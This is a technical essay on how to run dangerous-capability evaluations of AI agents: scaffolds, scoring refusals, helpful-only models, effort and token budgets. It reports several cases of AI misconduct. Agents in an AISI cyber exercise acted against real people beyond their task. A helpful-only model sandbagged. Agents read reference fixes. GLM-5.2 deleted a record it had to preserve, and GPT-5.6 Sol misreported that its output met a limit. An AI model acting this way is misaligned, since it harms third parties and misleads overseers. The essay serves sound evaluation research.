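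Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, using different procedures for different kinds of question, and enforcing the answer format. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds reduced the questions to a set of rules. A score of 0.91 is therefore good evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do with such a scaffold, but poor evidence that it understands other people's beliefs. Evaluators making a rule-out claim about misuse should still take the higher score seriously, because an attacker can also ask a stronger model to write a scaffold.

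### Rankings, levels and the number of scaffolds

These examples do not show how common the problem is. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 task attempts from 22 benchmarks to find out which conclusions agent leaderboards can support. They split the variation in results into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and the interactions among them. For one benchmark, with equal numbers of runs for each combination, the reliability of a ranking of models is

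R = V_model / (V_model + V_task/n_t + V_scaffold/n_s + V_rest/(n_t × n_s)).

V_model is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. V_task and V_scaffold measure how much the models' relative strengths change between tasks and between scaffolds. V_rest is the remaining variance, and n_t and n_s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. R is 1 if the benchmark would always rank the models correctly, and falls towards 0 as the ranking depends more on which tasks and scaffolds the evaluators chose.

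As the number of tasks grows, the two terms containing n_t approach zero and R approaches V_model / (V_model + V_scaffold/n_s). If V_model and V_scaffold are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, R can't exceed 2/3, however many tasks evaluators add. With four scaffolds, the limit is 4/5.

Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark rankings of complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. They also estimated the agreement between rankings of the same models on the same tasks under two randomly chosen scaffolds, which ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. Where having too few scaffolds was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097.

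Nine of the benchmarks came from a leaderboard with results for only two or three scaffolds on each, so the estimates for any single benchmark are rough. Even so, the ranges are wide enough that routinely testing with only one scaffold looks risky.

A rule-out claim, however, needs more than a reliable ranking. If a new scaffold raises every model's underlying performance by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and R does not reflect the change, even though the scaffold could lift a model past a danger threshold. R also measures performance averaged over scaffolds, whereas a rule-out claim concerns the highest score that any relevant scaffold would produce. A benchmark could therefore have an R close to 1 and still understate what every model on it can do.

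The study also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. This is METR's tradeoff on a larger scale. An evaluator who compares only the total scores will conclude that the scaffolds are interchangeable, even though an attacker who can use both will solve more tasks than with either one alone.

Scaffolds can also affect one metric more than another on the same tasks. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) introduced MBABench-2.0 in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. They tested more than 20 agents, drawn from eight models and four types of scaffold. To pass a task, an agent has to answer all the numerical questions correctly and meet nearly all of the applicable quality criteria, such as clear labels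 and formulas that others can check.

The best agent passed only 16 per cent of the tasks. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that the scaffold appears to substantially affect the quality of the finished spreadsheet. Because a pass requires both accuracy and quality, a scaffold that only improves the layout can raise the pass rate without changing the calculations. An evaluator who chose between scaffolds on numerical accuracy would miss that improvement.

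### Prompts that persuade

A prompt can likewise improve one measure at the expense of another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 4 December 2025) reports a study of how AI persuades people, led by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models had made.

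Changing the prompt made models up to 27 per cent more persuasive, and further training up to 51 per cent. These methods worked by getting the models to give more information in conversation. Where they increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce factual accuracy.

This may create a conflict for the evaluator, depending on whether high or low accuracy is dangerous. A laboratory worried about political disinformation might measure how far the model shifts people's opinions and what share of its claims are false. The persuasive prompt is then likely to be the worst case for both metrics, so the laboratory can report one setting.

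Now suppose the worry is a campaign whose messages have to survive fact-checking, so higher accuracy makes it more dangerous. The persuasive prompt is still the worst case for persuasion, but a plainer prompt may be the worst case for accuracy. Combining the two worst values would describe a model as persuasive as it is with the first prompt and as accurate as it is with the second, which perhaps no prompt can produce. The laboratory would do better to measure how far people's opinions move after conversations in which every claim is true.

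### Testing without the internet

Giving agents realistic tools can make a test less safe. Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, find published attack code and download software. AISI gave its agents internet access in an exercise that compared two simulated networks over 122 runs, to match what a capable human attacker has. It also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity.

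Some agents used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a few of its test environments were accidentally connected to the internet, and that some models took offensive action in the real world.

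AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced live monitoring of evaluations and tighter controls on internet access. The Institute had also reconsidered how it designs the tests, and said it could now resume most of them. In December it reported results from a new simulated company network called Zero Energy, and it had run every evaluation with the internet off (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

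OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Turning off the internet affects the two results differently.

For the Astra models, the result supports a rule-in claim about this network. The claim also covers attackers with internet access, since they can always run the model without it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes the results as a minimum. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also said better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

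The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to use, because the model had no internet access and might have found a tool or technique it needed online. A rule-out claim based on these runs would cover only attackers whose agents work offline, and attackers with an ordinary connection have little reason to keep their agents offline. More runs of the same test would not help, because they would not measure what the model can do with internet access.

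Other features of the test made it easier. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services that the designers had meant to protect. Help Net Security adds that the network had no security team responding to attacks, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A model that fails despite these advantages looks weaker than one that fails without them. But nobody knows how much they helped, or how much internet access would have helped, so the evaluator can't assume that the advantages made up for the lack of it.

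The Astra models began with access to internal systems, which also limits the rule-in claim for them. Their success does not show that they could break into the same network from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

An evaluator can replace part of what the internet provides by putting copies of technical documentation, software packages and published attack code on the closed network. The agent can then look things up without being able to reach other people's computers, but it still lacks live services and anything published after the copies were made. The evaluator can also run harmless tasks with and without internet access and measure the difference, but scaffold effects vary so much between benchmarks that the difference may not be the same for break-ins.

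If the evaluator can do neither, the claim should include the restriction. "GPT-5.6 Sol could not compromise the network" suggests a limit on the model. "GPT-5.6 Sol did not compromise the network in any run where it had no internet access and started with access to some internal systems" describes what happened and shows readers worried about a better-equipped attacker that the test did not cover one.

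## Deciding how refusals count

In the laboratory's first run, the standard version of the model refused 25 of the 100 tasks, and the evaluators have to decide how to score them. One option is to treat refusals as spurious failures, as METR's guidelines do. The right choice depends on the metric, because a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards but doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

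### Five treatments and their arithmetic

Let r be the share of tasks that a model refuses, and p its success rate on the tasks it attempts. If r is 0.3 and p is 0.5, the model refuses 30 out of 100 tasks, solves 35 and fails 35.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | (1 − r)p | 0.35 | The model would have failed every refused task |
| Exclude | p | 0.50 | The model is equally good at refused and attempted tasks |
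| Count as successes | (1 − r)p + r | 0.65 | The model would have solved every refused task |
| Rerun with other prompts | Depends on the reruns | – | The new wording gets a real attempt and doesn't make the task harder |
| Test a helpful-only model | That model's own success rate | – | The two versions have the same abilities |

Let q be the success rate that the model would have on the refused tasks if it attempted them with the same scaffold and effort. Its score on the whole set would be

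(1 − r)p + rq.

The evaluator can measure r and p from the run, but not q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Counting refusals as failures sets q to 0, excluding them sets it to p, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Only the last gives an upper bound whatever the value of q. A rule-out claim therefore needs the upper bound of 0.65 to be below the threshold, while a rule-in claim can use the lower bound of 0.35, because the model solved those tasks. The two bounds are r apart, so the range is wide when the model refuses often.

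The upper bound holds only for the scaffold and effort used in the run. The laboratory's standard version solved 40 tasks and refused 25 at medium effort, so its upper bound is 65, but the helpful-only version solved 68 at high effort.

Excluding refusals gives a score that differs from the full score by r(p − q), where r is the share of tasks refused, p is the success rate on the other tasks, and q is the success rate the model would have had on the refused ones. Suppose r is 0.3 and p is 0.5. If the refused tasks are harder than the rest, with q at 0.2, the full score is 0.41 and exclusion overstates it by 0.09. If they are easier, with q at 0.8, the full score is 0.59 and exclusion understates it by 0.09. Either is possible, because a model might refuse the most ambitious attacks, which are hard, or the textbook ones, which are easy both to carry out and to recognise as attacks.

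Excluding refusals can also distort comparisons, because models that refuse different tasks are scored on different tests. Suppose two models can each solve 45 of the 60 easier tasks and 5 of the 40 harder ones. The first attempts everything and scores 50 per cent. The second refuses the 40 harder tasks, so it is scored only on the easier ones and gets 75 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that refusals and ability are related. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models on biological tasks, found a subgroup in which models that refused more often also produced harmful output more often. The paper's likely explanation is that the more able models gave more partial refusals but still produced plausible harmful output when they complied. This finding compares models, so it doesn't give q for any one of them, but it is a reason to doubt that the refused tasks can be dropped without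 affecting the result.

Rerunning the refused tasks with other prompts can raise the lower bound. Suppose the evaluators reword the 30 refused tasks, and the model now attempts 20 of them and solves 8. The lower bound rises from 0.35 to 0.43. The upper bound stays at 0.65 unless the evaluators can show that the rewording kept all the information the model needs, since wording that makes a task look harmless may also leave some of it out. If they can show this, the 12 new failures count as real and the upper bound falls to 0.53, with only the 10 remaining refusals in doubt.

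### Recognising a refusal

The refusal rate also depends on how refusal is defined. A model may decline because a request is harmful, or say that it lacks the tools to carry the request out. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) records the two responses separately, since one reply can contain both. A reply that mentions only a limitation counts as a non-refusal, and a reply that declines without giving a reason counts as a refusal.

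The paper calls the first rule conservative, and it does keep the refusal count low, but a low count may be incautious when setting an upper bound on ability. If 10 of the 30 refusals in the example only mention a limitation, reclassifying them as failed attempts reduces the upper bound from 0.65 to 0.55. The reduced bound is correct if the model really lacked the means to do those tasks, but too low if the limitation was an excuse.

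Partial compliance is harder to classify. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its automated grader to count a reply as compliance if it includes the harmful details, even if the model also expresses concern. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, instead searches the first 500 characters of a reply for fixed refusal phrases. If a model opens with "I can't help with that" and then supplies the details anyway, the first rule counts the reply as compliance, but the second may count it as a refusal. An evaluator who counts such replies as failures misses an ability that the model has demonstrated.

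Developers often surround a model with classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and replies, so a block may come from a classifier instead of the model itself. Evaluators call classifiers system-level safeguards, while model-level safeguards come from the model's own training. When a classifier blocks a reply, the evaluator may receive an explanation or just an empty message.

### Empty replies in FUSE

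Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. FUSE treats empty replies in three ways, depending on what it is measuring:

- The knowledge score comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and an empty reply counts as a wrong answer.
- The defence score comes from 298 scenarios in which a red-team agent presses the model for harmful help over five rounds. An empty reply counts as a valid refusal.
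- The harm score comes from 200 open-ended queries. Only compliant replies receive a severity score, from 0 to 100, and FUSE reports the average alongside the share of queries that produced no compliant reply.

The expected harm per query is the compliance rate multiplied by the average severity. This has the same form as (1 − r)p, with severity in place of the success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average severity of 77.96 and did not comply with 18 per cent of queries, so its expected harm was 63.93. It visibly refused only 1 per cent of queries. The other 17 per cent produced empty replies, which Jin and colleagues think were caused by filtering outside the model.

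They also calculated expected harm on the assumption that the model would have answered those queries with its usual severity.

| Model | Empty replies count as harmless | Empty replies count at usual severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.27 | 73.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.93 | 77.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.06 | 66.27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.60 | 69.60 |

Opus 4.8 moves from third lowest of the 12 models to the highest. GPT-5.5 hardly moves, because most of its refusals were visible. Even the second column does not give upper bounds, because it sets q equal to p for empty replies, as excluding them would, and still counts visible refusals as harmless. Giving every unanswered query the maximum severity of 100 would raise Opus 4.8 to 81.93.

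The choice between these figures depends on the attacker. The first column applies to someone who can only use the filtered service, while the second may apply to someone who obtains the model without the filter. Jin and colleagues also warn that filters can differ between deployment tiers.

The same problem affects the defence scores. Opus 4.8 scored 99.6 out of 100, but this falls to 23.7 if scenarios with only empty replies count as zero. In the 57 scenarios without any empty replies, it scored 98.5. The model itself may refuse very reliably, but the other 241 scenarios are weaker evidence about the model.

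All these scores are better for ranking models than for measuring absolute risk. FUSE uses an automated judge, which rated harm 18.4 points higher than three human experts did on a sample of 50 replies.

### A helpful-only model is a different model

Testing a helpful-only version may not remove the need to guess q. Developers make such a version by changing the model, and the change may leave some refusals in place or affect the model's skill.

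Redwood Research's essay argues that helpful-only training will probably remove a general aversion to harm, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. Ordinary helpfulness training may not be enough. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that 94 per cent of the safety gains survived the second stage at its default strength and 90 per cent at a higher strength.

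*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found leftover refusals in some helpful-only models. Most were also sycophantic, incoherent in character and hard to steer with instructions. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the standard version when it had a goal that conflicted with accuracy. The study found that changes to training could reduce these problems.

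An evaluator should therefore also look for refusals in the helpful-only runs, and apply the same bounds if there are any. Anthropic ran such a check for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version, and had another model grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

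Removing refusals can also make a model less accurate. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on harmless reasoning benchmarks before and after removing refusals. With two exceptions, the altered models did worse, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of their original scores.

Jailbreaking an unaltered model can similarly reduce its performance. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured falls in accuracy of up to 92 per cent on questions with known answers. More capable models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that needed the least. In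 a preliminary test on an agentic task, the average loss was 40 per cent.

Suppose a model refuses a fraction r of tasks and succeeds on a fraction p of those it attempts. If refused and attempted tasks are equally hard, and removing all refusals reduces p by a fraction d, the score changes from (1 − r)p to (1 − d)p. Removing refusals therefore raises the score only if d is smaller than r.

| Refusal rate r | Loss of skill d | Score with refusals as failures | Score after removal |
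|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.077 | 0.35 | **0.46** |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.35** | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | **0.475** | 0.46 |

All three rows use p = 0.5. The losses come from jailbreaking, so they only illustrate how large a loss could be. A well-trained helpful-only model might lose nothing, and might even do better than the standard version on tasks that the standard version attempts. For example, the standard version might work on a break-in but leave out the final harmful step, which a grader would record as an ordinary failure.

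For a rule-out claim, the evaluator can run both versions and use the higher score. If the attacker could obtain both, a task should count as solved when either version solves it. It would be risky to lower the estimate on the assumption that jailbreaking will make the model less accurate for a real attacker. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) not rely on this loss of accuracy for the most advanced models.

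### Metrics that need the deployed model

Some metrics depend on the refusals that a helpful-only model lacks.

| Question | Version to test | Meaning of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model do this harmful task? | Helpful-only and standard | Missing information about ability |
| Do the safeguards stop an attacker? | Deployed, with its filters on | The safeguard worked |
| Does the model turn away legitimate users? | Deployed, with its filters on | An error |
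| How often does the model attempt harm unasked? | Deployed, in its usual scaffold | No attempt |

The third question concerns over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Suppose the laboratory sends its model 100 routine requests from network administrators. The standard version refuses 12 and the helpful-only version refuses 1. Neither version is a bounding setting, because the standard version is the worst case for over-refusal, while the helpful-only version is the worst case for break-in tasks, solving 55 to the standard version's 40.

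The laboratory could use only the standard version and score its refusals differently for each metric. Counting them as successes on the break-in tasks gives an upper bound of 65, and counting them as errors on the administrators' requests gives 12. This saves a run, but 65 is a looser estimate than the 55 tasks the helpful-only version solved.

Published evaluations often test different versions of a model to answer different questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from the final model with its safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. To test whether the model could run a political influence campaign by itself, Anthropic also used a helpful-only version. The final model refused the tasks, which showed that the safeguard worked but not how capable the model was. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed. Anthropic measured over-refusal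 separately, on harmless requests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar division. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI turned off American models' system-level safeguards when measuring ability, and left them on when testing the safeguards of the public versions. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used American models with these safeguards off.

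Turning off the filters does not stop a model from refusing. CAISI left model-level safeguards active throughout, so its ability scores could still include refusals. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. When r is zero, counting refusals as failures, excluding them and counting them as successes all give the same score. However, the check covered only ten of the benchmark's 41 tasks, and other models may refuse more often. CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so jailbreaking the model would have been a poor way to measure its ability.

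Safeguards can also hide a difference between two models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when both ran without safeguards, but about equally capable when both ran with safeguards. A developer who compared only the safeguarded versions could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

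*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore calls on companies to publish results from before and after they apply safeguards. At the time, Anthropic had reported only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which it did not clearly define, and Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place.

### What outside evaluators can obtain

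An independent evaluator can use a helpful-only version if, and only if, the developer provides one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible access arrangements into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Use for measuring ability |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Helpful-only versions, filters that can be switched off, and the model's written reasoning | Removes many refusals and helps to explain the rest |
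| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Allows further elicitation and shows when a filter intervened |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal activations and full access to the filters | May reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses |

Even the lowest access level includes a helpful-only version of the model, along with the model's written reasoning, which can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal from a real limit on ability. Charnock and colleagues think the EU Code of Practice requires at least this much access. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, for example to carry out a cyberattack, but argue that technical and legal controls can probably contain the risk. They based the levels on public information, so some companies may provide more access than they have disclosed.

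Evaluators are often short of time as well. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. They may have to leave refusals unresolved even if the developer would provide another version of the model.

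Evaluators without special access have to test the public version, where safeguards can hide what the model can do. In June, for example, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A member of the public who tests Fable 5 therefore learns little about what those partners can do with Mythos 5.

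An outside team can still report bounds. Suppose a university tests the public version of the laboratory's model with the simple scaffold at medium effort and gets the same 40 solved tasks and 25 refusals. Its report can state that the model would have solved between 40 and 65 tasks if it had attempted them all. If the danger threshold is 75 tasks, the team can conclude that the model doesn't reach it with that scaffold and effort. If the threshold is 60, the team can't tell whether the model reaches it, so a helpful-only version would be worth requesting.

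## Setting reasoning effort and token budgets

After choosing a scaffold and a treatment of refusals, the evaluator has to decide how much computation the model may use. This depends on the reasoning effort and the token budget, which stops the run after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). For the number of tasks solved, the maximum token budget nearly always gives the worst case, and the maximum reasoning effort usually does. For cost and speed, setting both to their maximum often doesn't give the worst case.

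### Tasks lost at higher effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, varying the effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. The models gave a single answer to each question in AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). They worked as agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and on 44 of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which involve repairing real software.

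On AIME, seven of the eight models had their best average score at the highest effort tested, though one of them did equally well a level lower. On the agent benchmarks, scores sometimes fell at higher effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" effort but only 73 at "xhigh", the next level up. Kimi K3's score fell from 80.9 per cent at "high" to 73.0 per cent at "max". At its highest effort, each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task that it had solved at its lowest.

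GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 tasks at both high and xhigh reasoning effort, eight only at high, and five only at xhigh, for a total of 81. An evaluator who ran only xhigh, believing it to be the worst case, would report 73 tasks, eight fewer than an attacker could solve by trying both levels.

### How much of the loss is chance

These figures come from one run per task at each level, and a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Suppose the two levels are equally good, and the model solves task i with probability pᵢ at either. One run through the benchmark solves Σpᵢ tasks on average. The number solved at least once in two runs is, on average,

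Σpᵢ + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second sum is positive whenever the model solves some tasks only part of the time. For example, suppose a model always solves 62 of the 89 tasks, solves another 26 half the time, and never solves the last one. On average, each run solves 75 tasks, two runs together solve 81.5, and 13 tasks change result between runs. These figures nearly match GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though effort has no effect in this example.

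The split between losses and gains could also easily be due to chance. If neither level were better, 13 changed tasks would split eight to five or more unevenly about 58 per cent of the time.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked their findings against DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each effort level. Reversals persisted about as often as expected by chance, so they call the losses "observed reversals" and do not claim that higher effort systematically makes the model worse at those tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the larger reversals. It solved 90 tasks at high effort and 85 at xhigh, losing 12 and gaining 7, with a task counted as solved if any of its four runs succeeded. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time.

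The DeepSWE runs also help show whether an attacker gains from mixing effort levels or just from having a second try. The researchers calculated how often a model would succeed if it retried each failed task once.

| Model | Low effort twice | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | **70.6%** |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | **72.0%** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | **79.9%** |
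| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | **64.2%** |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max effort) | 52.7% | 57.5% | **61.5%** |

For all five models, two attempts at the higher effort level beat one attempt at each level. Mixing levels might have done better if low effort had strengths that high effort lacked. An evaluator worried about a persistent attacker should therefore add attempts at the highest level before lower ones, unless repeated runs show that a lower level does better.

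The highest effort can still be a bounding setting even if a model loses some tasks in a single run. The hazard h_m(s) is an average over very many runs, and a drop of three in one run of 89 tasks can't establish that the average number of tasks solved falls.

### Changes in what the agent does

Effort can change how the model gets its results even when the total holds steady. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a copy of the software with its full history, which can include the fix that the programmers eventually made. GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at xhigh.

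Sun and colleagues then removed the history and limited internet access to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro | Low effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Solved, corrected environment | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Read the reference fix, original environment | 15.9% | 75.0% |
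| Tried to look up an answer online, corrected environment | 9.1% | 68.2% |

Extra effort seems to improve the model's programming in the original environment, but in the corrected one the model scores 59.1 per cent at both low and xhigh effort. With only 44 tasks, the true rate at either setting could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 72 per cent, so a modest benefit from effort may have gone undetected. Some other models still improved with effort in the corrected environment. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5 per cent at low to 70.5 per cent at max.

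The meaning of a rising score therefore depends on the claim being tested. Part of the rise at high effort is an artefact of the test if the claim is about writing repairs, but the search itself is worth measuring if the claim is about an agent that will search for any way to succeed. The scoring rule should settle whether a copied answer counts as a success, but the evaluator needs to know that changing the effort can change how often copied answers occur.

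Higher effort also led agents to check their work more. In a sample of tasks from the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models made more checks at their highest effort than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. More checking does not always help, because the agent may check for the wrong thing. On a Terminal-Bench task about DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's own test of that limit, while the low-effort run passed. On a task about cleaning up a software repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a record the task required it to preserve.

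### Evidence from other models and benchmarks

An earlier and larger comparison also found little benefit from higher reasoning effort. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. For four models, they compared a higher reasoning setting with a lower one or with none. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

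This is weak evidence about current models. The 21 include ties, so effort may have made little difference either way. For the three Claude models in the comparison, "high" effort meant a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens. The more recent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at full effort, uses about 86,000 tokens per answer on one difficult mathematics benchmark. The name of an effort level doesn't reliably show how much reasoning a model did, so a report should also give the number of tokens used.

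*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer reversal. In this benchmark, a model sees pictures from inside a simulated physical apparatus and must identify which outside controls produced the changes. On 200 six-step questions, where one wrong step fails the whole question, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5 per cent at low effort to 74.0 per cent at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent, or from 31 questions to 16.

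Chance is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's fall than for the Terminal-Bench losses. If the two settings were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 4 per cent of the time even if the two runs had no solved questions in common, and less often if they had any. The cause is uncertain. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can lead the model to attend to more details of an image without ensuring that it reads them correctly. Longer reasoning may also have left less room for the answer, because they kept the initial limit on output tokens fixed within each model, although they allowed an extra call to complete unfinished answers.

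GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement was uneven. At high effort, its score rose from 40 to 100 per cent on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 per cent on questions about light passing through a material under load. There were only ten questions for each apparatus, so the fall represents a difference of two questions. Still, an evaluator who reports each kind of task separately can't assume that one effort level will be the worst case for all of them.

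The best evidence for using maximum effort comes from DeepSeek's tests of its own model, which has an effort setting that runs from 1 to 100. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising the setting from 25 to 100 did not lower accuracy on any of eight reasoning benchmarks and raised the average from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent. Accuracy rose from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent on the hardest mathematics set, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond.

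DeepSeek's agent results also improved overall, from 82.4 to 90.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 66.0 to 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE. But when the company repeated both benchmarks with three scaffolds, most of the six benchmark-scaffold combinations had plateaus or dips at intermediate effort levels. Effort 75 could therefore score below effort 60 on a particular benchmark, even though effort 100 beats both.

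The training method helps to explain why a higher setting usually does better without being certain to. During training, DeepSeek subtracts a penalty from the model's reward for each answer. Up to a cap, the penalty is

k(b) × ℓ / L, with k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ).

Here b is the effort level, b_min is the lowest level used in training, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and k₀ and τ are constants. Raising b reduces the penalty per token. The model should learn to keep reasoning until the penalty for another token outweighs the added chance of success, which happens later at high effort.

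This method does not compare the model's answers across effort levels, so training does not directly penalize the model for doing worse at high effort on a particular task. Higher effort can produce a worse result if the extra reasoning fills the context window or leads the agent to replace a correct answer. Sun and colleagues make the same point about the training methods that several other developers have disclosed.

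For single-answer tests, the highest effort is a sensible starting point for a rule-out claim, but CaveBench is a reason to check it. For agents, the evaluator should run at least the top two levels, several times each. This also guards against another gap in the evidence, because Sun and colleagues did not run GPT-5.6 Sol at "max", the level above xhigh, in their own tests, as it cost too much.

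### Runs that end too early

A token budget affects a test differently from effort. Suppose the evaluator gives an agent a budget of B tokens and stops the run as soon as it solves the task. Let F(B) be the share of tasks solved within B tokens. F cannot fall as B rises, because every task solved within a smaller budget is also solved within a larger one. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way up to B whatever the limit, which may not hold if the scaffold shows the agent its remaining budget.

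A low token budget can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its tests of narrow cyber skills, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the limit is meant to keep results comparable. A model that reaches the limit might have been stuck or about to succeed.

Experiments with larger budgets suggest that the second possibility is common enough to matter. AISI found that about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. The latest models did even better with more than 100 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*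 reports a gain of around 22 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

Token limits probably understate capability more than they used to. Many older models plateaued quickly because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A fixed limit therefore holds back new models more than old ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

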